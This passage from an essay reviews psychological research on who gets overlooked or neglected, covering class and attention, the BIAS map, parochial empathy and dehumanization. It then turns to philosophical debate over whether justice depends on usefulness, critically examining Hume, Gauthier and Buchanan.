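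There is some better evidence that the same people can go from ignored to watched. *The Invisible Underclass* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on how people overlook those of low status, describes a 2004 experiment by Eberhardt and colleagues with White American men. These men ordinarily paid less attention to Black men's faces than to White men's. After brief exposure to cues related to crime, they paid more attention to the Black faces. So a cue that brings danger to mind may be enough to draw unwelcome attention to someone who is usually overlooked.

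Sesko and Biernat tested how well White participants recognized faces they had seen earlier and remembered who had said what in a group conversation. Participants made more mistakes about Black women than about White women, Black men or White men. A Black woman in such a group could make a good suggestion and see someone else get the credit.

People tend to picture a White woman when they think of women and a Black man when they think of Black people, so a Black woman is not a typical example of either group. Sesko and Biernat use this to explain why participants misrecognize Black women, whereas Neel and Lassetter might say that participants saw Black women as irrelevant to their goals. In support of the typicality explanation, *Capturing experienced invisibility among people with multiple stigmatized identities* (Sesko, Fisher and Biernat, 2026) cites a finding that participants who saw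 less overlap between their stereotypes of "women" and of "Black women" made more errors in recognizing Black women's faces. It also notes that participants tend to misrecognize Asian men rather than Asian women, and that stereotypes of Asians fit the women better than the men. Typicality explains both patterns, while irrelevance would also require a separate reason why Asian men should matter less than Asian women to the participants' goals.

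### Feeling invisible

Other researchers ask people when they feel overlooked. For *Not heard or remembered*, Sesko, Sternberg and colleagues (2026) had 301 American undergraduates report each evening for ten days whether others had failed to notice or hear them. Each additional stigmatized identity, such as being a woman, being gay or coming from a poor family, raised the odds of reporting this on a given day by 18%. If the increases compound, a student with four of these identities has nearly twice the odds of a student with none. Students slept worse and were in lower spirits on days when they felt invisible, which suggests that the experience is unpleasant even when nobody means any harm.

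Neel's own research looks at how invisibility varies with the situation, whereas the diary study treats it mainly as something that happens to certain kinds of people. In *Dynamic Invisibility*, Lam and Neel (2023) asked Black, East Asian and White men and women how invisible they felt to various people who were worried about their physical safety. The answers depended on the race and gender of both parties. *Invisibility Is Dynamic* (2026) extends this work with five studies of when a person feels invisible, rather than which people feel invisible most.

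If people ignore those who are irrelevant to their goals, someone who wants to be left alone could make herself irrelevant on purpose, sometimes by revealing a fact about herself. Schwartzman and Neel tested this idea by asking 184 lesbian, gay and bisexual people to describe a time they had revealed or hidden their sexual orientation, either to attract someone's attention or to avoid it. Independent coders found all four combinations in the answers. Twenty-four people had come out in order to be ignored, nearly always to put off an unwanted suitor. Thirty-seven had hidden their orientation in order to be noticed, for instance as a serious candidate in a job interview.

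Participants found some of these more natural than others. Of the 48 people asked about coming out to get attention, 43 told a story that fitted, compared with 21 of the 44 asked about coming out to avoid it. In a second study, 241 people imagined one of the four situations, and those who imagined seeking attention expected to feel much better than those who imagined avoiding it. The first study asked how much attention the other person had paid as a result, but it relied on participants' memories and did not include the other person's account. The second study used only imagined situations.

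### Class and attention to other people

If people pay attention to those they need, then people who need others less, such as the rich, should pay less attention to others. This would matter a great deal for anyone who depends on the rich. Dietze and Knowles (2016) tested the idea in *Social Class and the Motivational Relevance of Other Human Beings* by measuring where people look.

Researchers first asked pedestrians in New York to walk about a block wearing Google Glass, glasses with a small camera, supposedly to test the device. Afterwards the pedestrians reported their social class, and coders who did not know their answers timed every look at another person in the videos. Among the 61 people in the analysis, those of higher class looked at others just as often but for less time.

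In two eye-tracking studies that followed, 76 and 82 students looked at street photographs for seven seconds each. Higher-class students spent less time looking at the people, but class made no significant difference to the time spent looking at things such as cars and shops. In a final experiment, 393 people recruited online watched two alternating sets of pictures and tried to spot which picture had changed. Higher-class participants were slower to notice when a face had changed but no slower to notice when an object had, which suggests that the difference does not come from a deliberate decision to look away.

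Only eight of the more than 600 people across the four samples called themselves upper class, so the studies mostly compare the working class with the middle and upper-middle classes. When Dietze and Knowles pooled their data and tested five measures of class together, the class that people named and their education still predicted attention, but income did not. The main analysis combined all the photographs, which showed business people as well as homeless people, so it does not show whether well-off students paid less attention to those who were of no use to them. Dietze and Knowles also left out anyone a student never looked at, because they could not tell lack of interest from a failure to see. The eye-tracking results therefore cover short looks but not cases where a student overlooked someone entirely.

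A poorer person may look at strangers for longer without feeling any goodwill toward them. Strangers may cause her trouble more often, or she may just be more curious, as Dietze and Knowles acknowledge.

Later research has supported a wider link between class and sensitivity to others, but it has not repeated the test of attention. Dietze and Knowles (2020) replicated an earlier finding, questioned by critics, that lower-class people are better at reading emotions. They also found that lower-class people are better at taking another person's visual perspective. *A Lower-Class Advantage in Face Memory* reports that they remember faces better too. Its explanation is the most relevant to unneeded people. It proposes that people with more money and possessions need others less, while those with less depend on one another to get by and so learn to treat other people as likely to matter.

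### From being overlooked to being abandoned

A woman who tells a persistent colleague that she is a lesbian makes herself irrelevant to his romantic goals, but he would presumably still call an ambulance if she collapsed at work. Being irrelevant to one person for one purpose is very different from losing his help, and even more different from losing one's rights.

People can also be needed and still be treated as invisible. He and colleagues describe interviews and questionnaires with 199 cleaners at American universities. Many said that students and staff looked through them or did not respond to a friendly gesture. The cleaners found this hurtful, but the universities kept paying them because they still needed the floors cleaned.

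Nearly all the research measures attention, memory or the feeling of being ignored. According to He and colleagues, psychologists have concentrated on attention and memory and neglected emotion and behaviour. Their paper mentions a study in which low-income Black women in the United States reported unfair treatment when they sought medical care. This is closer to abandonment, but it does not show that irrelevance was the cause, because a doctor may treat a patient badly out of contempt. Sesko, Fisher and Biernat plan to test whether people who feel invisible also report that others deny them services or power. The results will be useful, but they will also leave the motive unclear.

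To get from being overlooked to being abandoned, one has to assume several more things about the person and those around him:

- He needs something he cannot get for himself, such as food, medicine or protection from violence.
- Everyone who could provide it overlooks him, and not just one passer-by with something else on her mind.
- They go on overlooking him for long enough to do serious damage.
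- What he receives depends on their attention, and no rule or standing payment supplies it without them.
- They do nothing even when he makes himself noticed.
- Neither duty, affection nor fear of the law moves them to help somebody who is of no use to them.

The experiments give little reason to expect that invisibility will last. They use glances and short videos, and if invisibility depends on the perceiver's goals, as Neel and Lassetter believe, people may notice someone they ignored an hour earlier. But powerful people can have very stable goals. A minister who wants to be re-elected has the same reason to overlook people who never vote every day until the election, and he is unlikely to meet many of them by accident.

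The assumption that people would do nothing even after they noticed is harder to defend. Participants who missed a man walking through a ball game were busy counting passes, and there is no reason to think they would have ignored him if he had fallen over and shouted for help. They resemble Lillehammer's hurried priest, whose fault was inattention. Abandoning a man asking for food requires indifference, which a test of attention does not measure.

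Inattention can still make abandonment more likely, because people seldom correct a wrong they have not noticed. Research from 2021 by Waldfogel and colleagues, as described by He and colleagues, examined whether people notice unfair treatment in group discussions and in hiring. Their ideology partly determined what they noticed, and unfair treatment of women, ethnic minorities and lower-class people could go unnoticed. People treated this way have to get others to see the problem before asking them to fix it.

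Powerful people can also abandon people they are well aware of. A finance minister may know exactly how many families will lose their benefit under his budget, and cut it anyway because they can neither help nor harm him and so are irrelevant to his goals. The evidence on glances and faces is therefore only indirect evidence about abandonment. Neel and Lassetter's idea that people sort others by what they can do for a goal is more useful, and researchers could test it directly by measuring who gets help.

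### The infant and the problem of circularity

A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a goal. Most parents are captivated by their newborn baby, even though it cannot work, pay or fight, keeps them awake, and stops them from doing most of what they were doing a month earlier. Judged by those earlier goals, the baby offers no opportunity and is a considerable obstacle, so the theory would wrongly predict that most parents are hostile to it.

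Neel and Lassetter can answer that looking after one's children is itself a goal. The University of Toronto's page *Rebecca Neel* lists caring for family members among the motivations that shape whom people value, fear or ignore. The baby is therefore highly relevant to its parents. This reasoning is sensible for parents, but it creates a problem if it applies to everybody. A woman who sends money to famine victims has the goal of relieving famine, so the victims are relevant to her. A stray cat is likewise relevant to a man who feeds it, because he has the goal of feeding it.

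The claim that people do not care about those who are irrelevant to their goals is true by definition if caring how someone fares counts as having a goal. Anyone a person cares about would then be relevant to one of her goals, so even her kindness towards a stranger who is of no use to her could not count as evidence against the claim.

One way to make the theory testable is to fix the list of goals in advance. In their disclosure study, Schwartzman and Neel sorted people's reasons under motives such as protecting oneself, making friends, finding a partner and caring for kin. A baby matters to its own parents, but a baby left on a stranger's doorstep serves none of the stranger's goals on this list, so the theory predicts that he will ignore it. Most people would not, so the theory in this form is false as a universal rule. A defender of the theory might be tempted to lengthen the list. Schwartzman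 and Neel added a motive for getting and keeping jobs after many participants had mentioned one, and they broadened caring for kin to include staying on good terms with one's family. That does no harm in a study meant to find out what people's reasons are, but making such changes in a test of the theory would protect it from the evidence.

Another way is to measure the goal before measuring the response. The ball-game experimenters gave participants a goal and then checked whom they noticed. Later researchers found that the goal had no effect, which shows that the prediction could fail. One could do the same with infants by asking people how much they want to look after children before measuring how quickly they respond to a crying baby that is not theirs. Le Forestier and colleagues also found that people's ratings of how relevant their groups were correlated only modestly and variably with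 their attitudes towards those groups. So relevance, at least as psychologists measure it, is not the same as liking. This supports the theory as an account of attention, but the theory takes people's concern for others as given and cannot explain why a powerful person would have or lack it.

To understand who gets abandoned, it is more helpful to separate goals by whether a substitute would satisfy them. An employer wants clean floors, and if a machine cleaned them as well and more cheaply, that goal would no longer give him a reason to keep the cleaner. Parents want their own baby to be well, and being offered a healthier one would not satisfy them. Goals like the employer's make a person useful, while the parents' goal is a form of concern for the person herself, which the narrower theory leaves out. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a king who wants an heir might accept any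 healthy son, but it can be drawn without knowing beforehand who will receive care.

If goals are defined in this narrower way, the infant is irrelevant to them, yet people look after it anyway. The theory then claims that irrelevance is a risk, because people are less likely to notice and help someone who is of no use to them unless they care about that person for their own sake. The size of the risk depends on how common such care is among those with the means to help. Parents care for a baby without its having to earn it, but unneeded adults depend largely on the generosity of elites, and an unemployed man of fifty cannot count on the same care from a minister he has never met.

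## Neglect and attack as different harms

A minister with no use for an unemployed man could attack him by sending the police to harass him, or neglect him by cutting his benefit. Neglect can kill as surely as attack, as it has in famines, but the two may have different psychological causes. In *The BIAS Map*, Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007) proposed that people tend to attack groups that seem to wish them harm and neglect groups that seem incapable. If they are right, people who are harmless and of no use are more likely to be neglected than attacked.

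The BIAS map ("behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes") builds on the older stereotype content model. According to that model, people want to know what strangers intend and whether they are able to do it. A group that seems to mean well counts as warm, and one that seems able to carry out its intentions counts as competent. People make both judgments based on the group's place in society. They see groups that compete with their own as cold and other groups as warm, and they see high-status groups as competent and low-status groups as incompetent. Workers who lose their jobs may therefore start to look less able, even though they know as much as they did before.

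The map also predicts behaviour. Warmth predicts whether people actively help a group or actively harm it, for example by harassing its members. Competence predicts passive treatment, which takes less effort and is less obviously deliberate. People cooperate with a group they see as competent when it is convenient, and ignore or fail to provide for a group they see as incompetent. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, explain that people need to respond quickly to a stranger's hostility but not to his incompetence. People seek out those who have status and resources, hoping to share in them, and neglect those who "have nothing to offer".

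| How people see the group | American examples | Typical emotion | Predicted treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Students, the middle class | Admiration | Active help and cooperation |
| Cold and competent | Rich people, Asian people, Jewish people | Envy | Cooperation in normal times, attack in a crisis |
| Warm and incompetent | Older people, disabled people | Pity | Active help and neglect |
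| Cold and incompetent | Homeless people, welfare recipients | Contempt | Attack and neglect |

Cuddy and her colleagues tested the map with two surveys (616 people in total) and two experiments (350 people). In the main survey, a representative sample of 571 American adults each rated four of 20 social groups by telephone. Across the 20 groups, warmth correlated with active help at 0.73 and with active harm at −0.55. Competence correlated with cooperation at 0.77 and with passive harm at −0.68, but only weakly with active harm, at −0.20. The four predicted correlations were smaller, between 0.34 and 0.64 in size, when the researchers compared individual answers instead of group averages.

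In the experiments, students responded to an invented group of immigrants. In one, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the group sounded. Passive harm was about 0.6 standard deviations higher towards an incompetent group than a competent one, and active harm was about 0.7 standard deviations higher towards a cold group than a warm one. In the other, they varied the emotion the group aroused. The results again matched the map's predictions, though pity and envy had smaller effects than admiration and contempt.

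These results support the idea that attack and neglect have different causes, but they come from questionnaires. In the telephone survey, people said how Americans in general treat each group, so their answers may reflect common beliefs about discrimination more than discrimination itself. The survey also measured passive harm by asking whether Americans "exclude" or "demean" a group. Demeaning someone requires noticing them, so this measure of passive harm is not quite the same as neglect.

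### Pity and the people nobody thinks about

Older and disabled people are the groups on the map that most resemble the harmless and unneeded. In the American surveys, older people scored 3.78 out of 5 for warmth but only 2.63 for competence, and respondents said people mostly feel pity and sympathy for them. In the telephone survey, the groups that aroused more pity received more active help (a correlation of 0.51) but also more passive harm (0.65). Nursing home staff can do both to the same man if they wash and feed him every day but never ask him what he would like to do.

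Pity also depends on whether people think someone deserves it. Cuddy and colleagues argue that people pity those whose misfortunes seem outside their control and who would help themselves if they could, but feel angry at those who seem to have chosen unemployment or gambled their money away. This is why welfare recipients are in the contempt corner of the map even though few of them are dangerous. Other people see them as competing for money that taxpayers would like to keep, much like the "social parasites" in Buchanan and Powell's account. If a man's factory has closed, neighbours who know about the closure could therefore pity him, while those who think he turned down work could feel contempt for him.

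The evidence for this last step is mixed. In an experiment with another invented group of immigrants, the researchers expected participants to feel the most contempt when the group had low status and competed with locals. That version received less contempt than two of the other three. Cuddy and colleagues suggest that participants did not want to admit to strong dislike, but point out that people readily reported contempt for real groups such as the homeless.

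Indifference is a bigger gap in the map. Pitying someone requires thinking of him and feeling something about him. In the telephone survey, pity statistically accounted for the whole link between low competence and passive harm, which suggests that the typical neglecter on the map does have feelings about the people he neglects. Cuddy and colleagues think he may be avoiding those feelings, like a viewer who switches off an appeal for starving children because it makes him sad. An indifferent viewer would have no reason to switch it off.

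Each corner of the map comes with an emotion, so the map has no place for a group about which people feel nothing. The way researchers choose groups makes this hard to correct. They usually ask some people to name the important groups in their society and other people to rate those groups, so a group that nobody thinks of is never rated. The invisibility that Neel and Lassetter describe would be most severe for these groups. Researchers could look for it by adding obscure groups to the list, asking people how often they think about each one, and measuring whether they would give up anything to help it.

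### Warmth that depends on social norms

If older and disabled people rely on the goodwill of others, it matters whether that goodwill is sincere. Psychologists in Belgium and France suspected that some of it is insincere, and ran four studies in France, mostly with students. In the first, 201 participants judged how acceptable it is in French society to express a negative attitude towards 47 groups. Groups seen as warm but incompetent were the most protected from criticism, scoring about 6 on a seven-point scale, while other kinds of group scored about 5.

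The second study measured how far its 160 participants avoided prejudice because they feared disapproval. A week later, the participants did a word-recognition task and then rated older and disabled people. The researchers falsely told some of them that the task was a new kind of lie detector. People who believe that a machine can read their attitudes tend to answer more frankly. The supposed lie detector lowered ratings of warmth from 5.7 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale among participants who worried a lot about disapproval, and from 5.1 to 4.4 among those who worried little.

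In the last two studies, with 137 and 247 participants, the researchers replaced the lie detector with the results of a supposed opinion survey. Some participants read that most people prefer honesty about other groups to political correctness, and others read that most people think it essential to avoid discrimination. Those who worried about disapproval gave much lower warmth ratings after reading about honesty. In the larger study, their warmth ratings for seven protected groups were 3.9 out of 5 after the message against discrimination and just under 3 after the message about honesty. Among participants who worried little, the message made no significant difference in the larger study. In the smaller study, the message about honesty lowered their warmth ratings too, but much less than it did among those who worried a lot. Competence ratings changed less than warmth ratings in all three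 experiments.

The researchers conclude that some people express warmth towards protected groups without feeling it. People who care what others think may instead have been conforming both times, first to a norm of kindness and then to a norm of bluntness. This explanation fits the lie-detector study less well, although participants there may have guessed that the researchers expected harsher answers. Under either explanation, what these people say about disabled people depends on what they think others will approve of, so a popular politician who mocks disabled people could change what they say.

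None of the studies measured whether anyone gave or withheld help, and insincere warmth can still be useful. A councillor who votes for a wheelchair ramp only because she is afraid of looking heartless still helps get it built. But if voters stop caring whether she looks heartless, she has no reason to vote for the next one. People who cannot work or retaliate are especially vulnerable to such a change because they have no leverage once helping them no longer wins approval.

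### Empathy for one's own group

People who neglect outsiders may still be empathetic in general. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial empathy predicts reduced altruism and the endorsement of passive harm*, suspected that how people treat outsiders depends less on their overall empathy than on their parochial empathy, the difference between their empathy for their own group and for others. They use "passive harm" to mean withholding help from outsiders or preventing others from easing outsiders' suffering.

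In the first experiment, 84 Americans joined an English-speaking team that would compete against Arabic speakers at solving puzzles. They read about good and bad events in the lives of people on both teams, such as a serious illness, and reported how each event made them feel. Later they could solve up to 20 extra puzzles, each earning ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent Society. In a follow-up a week later, they said what share of American visas should go to Arabs and divided money between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen.

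On average, the Americans felt only slightly more empathy for their own side (80.7 against 78.3). But those with a wider gap did less for Arabs on every measure, with correlations of about 0.24 or more. Bruneau and his colleagues found a similar pattern among Hungarians thinking about refugees and Greeks thinking about Germans. In all three samples, people with more empathy for outsiders treated them better, and people with more empathy for their own group treated outsiders worse, even after the researchers accounted for participants' general compassion.

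So a politician who is visibly moved by his own supporters' troubles may be no kinder, or even less kind, to everyone else. However, these studies measured empathy and behaviour without changing either, so they cannot show that one caused the other. All three also involved outsiders whom many participants had reason to resent or fear, and preventing other people from delivering aid is closer to a siege than to neglect. Studies of outsiders who arouse no strong feelings would be better evidence of how people treat those who are neither threatening nor useful.

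Researchers can narrow the gap in empathy between groups fairly easily, at least in a laboratory. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015), in *Minding the Gap*, divided people into invented groups and found that a short description of an individual reduced the gap, apparently because readers took less notice of which group the person belonged to. Descriptions of what the person was thinking or feeling worked best. This is encouraging for people whom others overlook, but it can help them only if someone takes enough interest in them to write the descriptions and other people read them.

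### Seeing people as objects

Descriptions of thoughts and feelings may work partly because people tend to forget that strangers have them. In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam treats this as one of two ways of denying that someone is fully human. In the animalistic form, people deny others the qualities that separate humans from animals, such as self-control, refinement and moral sense, and tend to feel disgust or contempt for them. In the mechanistic form, people deny others qualities that seem basic to human nature, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of their own. They see those others as objects or machines, and Haslam expects them to feel indifference rather than disgust.

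Mechanistic dehumanization does not require conflict or dislike. Haslam compares it to what the anthropologist Alan Fiske calls a null relationship, in which people disregard others entirely as social partners. For example, a commuter might step around a man sleeping in a station as she would a suitcase. This comes close to the plain indifference missing from the BIAS map.

There is reasonable evidence that the two ideas of humanity are distinct. When Haslam and his colleagues asked people which personality traits are unique to humans and which are part of human nature, the two sets of ratings were unrelated or negatively related. In a word-association task, people linked artists with animals and businesspeople with machines.

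The example of businesspeople also shows that seeing a group as machine-like does not by itself lead to neglect, since businesspeople have money and others want to deal with them. The same is true in modern medicine, one of Haslam's main examples of the mechanistic form, where a surgeon who thinks of her patient as a faulty engine may still operate on him very well. Haslam also lists disability as a typical setting for the animalistic form, which goes with disgust, so his theory does not clearly predict that people who are harmless and unneeded will be treated with indifference.

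Most tests of dehumanization have examined its animalistic form. Cuddy and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study by Harris and Fiske in which people looked at groups they considered cold and incompetent. A brain area that normally responds to other people did not respond to these groups, but an area linked with disgust did. So the people who seemed least human to the participants aroused disgust, although Haslam allows that someone can be disgusted by a person's condition and indifferent to his suffering at the same time.

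Other researchers have questioned whether people deny outsiders their humanity. Early experiments found that people attribute fewer uniquely human emotions, even unpleasant ones, to outsiders than to their own group. Critics have since tested uniquely human emotions that make a group look bad, and argue that people may instead see outsiders as less moral or less mature. Neither the brain scans nor these experiments test Haslam's claim that seeing people as objects leads to indifference. The claim is plausible, but it would be more convincing if researchers showed that people who see a group this way both feel little about its suffering and do less to relieve it.

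### When neglect becomes culpable

Suppose the old man on the bench opposite the shop slumps over one freezing evening and lies there until morning. The shopkeeper has not touched him. Whether the shopkeeper did wrong depends on what he knew and why he did nothing, and Lillehammer's analysis of indifference helps distinguish the possibilities.

The shopkeeper may have been too busy serving a queue of customers to notice. Lillehammer does not think inattention is always a fault. Nobody should blame a pedestrian who ignores the people he passes because he is watching out for bicycles. Inattention becomes a fault when a person's goal is not important enough to justify what he overlooks. The shopkeeper is probably innocent on a busy evening, but a warden whose job is to check the street for people sleeping outside would be at fault if he stayed in to watch football.

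Some critics of modern institutions think that bureaucracy and the division of labour inevitably blind people in this way. An official in a benefits office might see only a target for closing cases and never learn that one of them was the old man's. Lillehammer thinks the critics exaggerate, because institutions consist of people who can question an order, ask to be excused from it or refuse to carry it out. The official can ask what happens to people after she closes their files, and she ought to ask if she has reason to suspect that some of them go hungry.

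Alternatively, the shopkeeper may have seen the old man fall, felt nothing and gone home. Lillehammer calls a person complicit in a wrong if he knows about it or is wilfully unaware of it, and voluntarily does not report it, protest or intervene when he could. This fits the shopkeeper fairly well, since he could have called an ambulance. But complicity usually means taking a lesser part in somebody else's wrongdoing, and nobody attacked the old man. If the shopkeeper is to blame, it must be because he had a duty to help. Lillehammer notes that many people accept such a duty when helping demands little of them. Some European countries have punished certain failures to rescue since just after the Second World War, whereas English-speaking countries have tended to leave the matter to conscience, except where there is a special relationship, such as between parent and child.

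A person who notices and does nothing can have an excuse. Lillehammer imagines that robbers near Jericho had one of their own pretend to be dead, then attacked whoever stopped to help. A traveller might then have hurried past out of reasonable fear. He also mentions a prisoner dying of exhaustion, who is in no state to care about anyone else. Such excuses may cover some kinds of help and not others. If the shopkeeper was afraid to approach a stranger in the dark, that would explain why he didn't cross the road, but not why he didn't phone for help.

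The shopkeeper may instead have seen a dark shape on the bench, suspected that something was wrong and pulled down the blind. He could then say truthfully that he did not know the old man was ill. Lillehammer's definition of complicity treats such ignorance like knowledge, which seems right, because the shopkeeper knew enough to want to avoid knowing more. Yet he was probably not indifferent. If he had cared nothing for the old man and had not feared blame, he would have had no reason to pull down the blind. A passer-by who knocked and told him what had happened might well get him to help, but would add no new information for a shopkeeper who had seen everything and felt nothing.

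Getting people to notice someone in need does not always make them care. Lillehammer observes that people may find it harder to help a destitute family that has moved in nearby than a child in a charity's television advertisement, who will never be their neighbour. He adds that people often ignore need close to them even when they feel no threat. These are observations about ordinary life, not experimental results, but they count against any version of the threat account in which people exclude only those they fear. They also suggest that distance can sometimes help. People who would dislike having the old man in their building may be willing to pay taxes for a service that looks after him somewhere else.

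Blame is hardest to assign when a whole population goes without help, because many people contribute to the result. Officials who stop benefit payments can say that they did not make the rule, and the minister responsible for it can say that he never stopped anybody's payment. Lillehammer rejects the conclusion that nobody is responsible, but he does not offer a principle for dividing the responsibility. A sensible principle would give more of it to people with more power to find out what is happening and change it. A minister, for example, can order a survey of the families who lost their benefit. If he decides against it because the results might embarrass him, he cannot use his ignorance as an excuse.

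## Whether moral standing depends on usefulness

Anyone who blames a minister for letting families go hungry assumes that he owed them something. Some philosophers have argued that justice holds only between people who can help or harm one another. If these philosophers are right, families who can neither help nor harm the minister may appeal to his kindness, but he does them no injustice by letting them starve.

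This claim about justice is easily confused with the claim that people in fact extend concern only to those who are useful to them, but either could be true without the other. If everybody ignored useless people, everybody might be acting unjustly. People might also feed their useless neighbours out of affection, even if they owed them nothing.

### Hume's weak creatures

In 1751 the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans suffer for mistreating them. Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would be under no restraint of justice towards them. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, connects the passage with rough equality of power, one of the conditions Hume thought justice depends on.

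The creatures have minds much like ours. As *Hume on Resentment* points out, they can obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their inferior position. But they have no part in the conventions that create rights, and get no benefit from them. Their resentment is like that of humans, but nobody has to take notice of it because they have no leverage.

The creatures in Hume's example could be useful to their masters, cooking and cleaning all day, and still have no claim to justice, because Hume's test is whether they can retaliate. Buchanan (1993), in *The Morality of Inclusion*, tentatively groups Hume with the Greek philosopher Epicurus and with Glaucon, a character in Plato's *Republic*, as basing justice on the power to harm. Glaucon says that people lose more by suffering injustice than they gain by inflicting it, so those who cannot inflict it without also suffering it make a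 pact not to wrong each other. A person too weak to wrong anybody has nothing to offer in such a pact. Other philosophers base justice on the power to contribute, and someone who is both harmless and useless fails their test as well as Hume's.

Hume leaves the creatures some protection, though it is unclear how much. Gentle treatment rules out beating them, but it may not require anyone to feed a creature too old to work. A neglected creature also cannot claim food as a right and depends on its master's kindness.

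### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), excerpted in Farrelly's anthology *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004), the philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on people's ability to contribute. He wanted to show that even people who take no interest in one another have reason to accept moral limits on what they do.

Gauthier starts from the fact that people can often do better by cooperating than by each pursuing their own interest. Two farmers who share a well will both be worse off if each takes as much water as he likes. Rational people would therefore agree to limits. He argues that it is also rational to be the kind of person who keeps such agreements with others who keep them, because such people get opportunities to cooperate that cheats miss.

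The agreement also has to settle who gets what. Gauthier measures each person's stake as the gap between the least she would accept and the most she could get before the others preferred to leave her out. In a fair bargain, the largest proportion of her stake that anyone concedes is as small as possible. Someone who adds nothing to what the others can produce without her has no stake, because the others would rather leave her out than give her anything.

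Gauthier accepts this result. His theory excludes duties that only transfer benefits without increasing them. He thinks that for some centuries technology let more and more people in Western societies raise the average level of well-being, which made it plausible to see these societies as ventures for mutual advantage. But newer technology, especially in medicine, allows ever larger transfers to people who lower the average. These people, he writes, "are not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory".

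He is thinking mainly of disabled people. He makes an exception for the old, who earned their benefits through earlier work. On this reasoning, a miner who loses his job at sixty has a claim to a pension, but his grandson, who has never found a job, has no similar claim.

### The argument and the objection from disability

Gauthier's reasoning about people who cannot contribute comes down to five steps:

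1. A moral demand binds a person only if she has reason to obey it.
2. She has reason to obey it only if accepting such demands serves her own interests.
3. Accepting demands about how she treats somebody serves her interests only if he can add to what they produce together. (On Hume's version, he must be able to harm her.)
4. Some people can neither contribute nor do harm.
5. Therefore she owes those people no justice.

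The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. Buchanan thinks the conclusion is bad enough to justify that. In a 1990 article that Farrelly also reprints, he calls this family of views "justice as reciprocity". Its central thesis is that people have a right to a share of society's resources only if they contribute, or at least could contribute, to the gains from cooperation. On this view, someone born with a disability so severe that they can never contribute would have no right to even the barest support, however rich their society was and however much the support would help them.

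Gauthier applies the same limit to all moral rights, including the right not to be killed. Buchanan points out that, on this view, people would violate no rights if they used non-contributors for experiments on pain, tested bullets on them or ate them.

Justice as reciprocity says that people have no rights except those they get through contributing. This sounds more reasonable than it is because it resembles a much weaker claim about who should share in the gains from a particular project. If ten people start a bakery, only those who work in it or put money into it may have a claim to the profits. But everybody, including people who could never work in a bakery, can still have a right to enough to eat.

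Buchanan distinguishes Gauthier's version of the view, which rests on self-interest, from one that rests on fairness. The fairness version holds that people who benefit from one another's contributions owe one another something in return. It expresses a common feeling that people should not take without giving, but that feeling is mostly about people who could contribute and choose not to. It is hard to see what is unfair about feeding someone who cannot contribute.

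Defenders of reciprocity can reply by counting potential contributions as well as actual ones, as Gauthier does. This gives rights to healthy children, who would otherwise have none until they produced more than they consumed. It does not help a child who will never be able to work.

Gauthier also proposes a rule, the proviso, that forbids people to improve their own position by making someone else's worse than it would be if the two had no dealings. But he says the rule has no force among beings who cannot hope to cooperate for mutual advantage, so it fails to protect people when they most need it. Buchanan calls the proviso an ad hoc addition that softens a harsh theory by bringing in the kind of moral judgment the theory was supposed to avoid.

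Even if the proviso covered everybody, it would forbid attack much more clearly than neglect. A rich man who walks past a starving one does not make him worse off than if they had never met. The proviso might still help the starving man if the rich had fenced off all the land, since he could have grown his own food without them.

A defender could also question the third premise. A baker may have nothing to gain from a severely disabled girl, but her father buys his bread and will go elsewhere if the baker mistreats her. Self-interest then gives the baker a reason to treat her well. Beaudry argues in *Disability and Contractual Expectations* that recent attempts to fit people with severe intellectual disabilities into contract theories either fail to give them a robust moral status or make that status derivative or contingent. The girl's protection has this weakness because it depends on her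 father being a customer, and an orphan with the same disability would not have that protection.

Buchanan instead proposes what he calls subject-centred justice, which bases a person's rights on facts about the person, such as what she needs or can experience and do, and not on her power to affect others. Accepting this view means rejecting the premise that people have reason to obey only moral demands that serve their interests. It fits ordinary moral judgment and the law much better. American law, for example, gives the same basic rights to everybody it recognizes as a person, whether or not they can contribute. In *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, Buchanan (2012) describes human rights as a direct repudiation of morality based on reciprocity, and says people built this repudiation into international law in response to the crimes of the Second World War.

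Some subject-centred theories do not protect everyone. Buchanan's example is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. It counts the well-being of people who are not useful equally, but it might still deny rights to some severely disabled people if recognizing those rights reduced total well-being.

Gauthier's best counter-argument is that subject-centred theories cannot give a selfish person any reason to comply. Under these theories, other people's needs matter, but he can answer that they don't matter to him. This is true, but it is a weak objection to a theory of what is just. A slave owner may have no selfish reason to free his slaves, but few people would conclude that he treats them justly. Buchanan, defending the philosopher John Rawls, similarly argues that principles of justice do not have to appeal to the self-interest of those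 who profit most from injustice.

So the claim about justice is probably false, at least in Gauthier's form. His theory is more convincing as a prediction about what purely selfish people would agree to. People without leverage have reason to worry about such an agreement, whether or not it is just.

### Who decides what counts as a contribution

Whether somebody can contribute depends partly on how other people have arranged the work. A strong man who cannot read may be an excellent packer in a warehouse where the foreman shouts the orders. If the owner replaces the foreman with written instructions on a screen, the man becomes useless without having changed.

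In a 1990 article, Buchanan objects to justice as reciprocity on the grounds that people's ability to contribute depends partly on how their society is organized. Mild intellectual disability combined with dyslexia can shut a person out of a society that runs on written contracts and complicated rules, but might hardly matter among hunter-gatherers. Many adults classified as incompetent in modern societies could participate fully in a peasant village. Buchanan adds that protecting such people may not be the only reason societies exclude them. More capable people also benefit from a more complicated system, and they would lose some of that benefit if they had to slow down for everyone else.

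This creates a conflict of interest that reciprocity cannot settle. Under the theory, contributors have obligations to one another once a system is in place, but who becomes a contributor depends on which system is chosen. If the powerful owed something only to contributors, they could reduce what they owed by choosing a system in which fewer people contribute. A defender could answer that the powerful should count anyone who would be able to contribute under some workable system. That would include nearly everyone, but the powerful have no self-interested reason to count people this way when the existing system suits them better.

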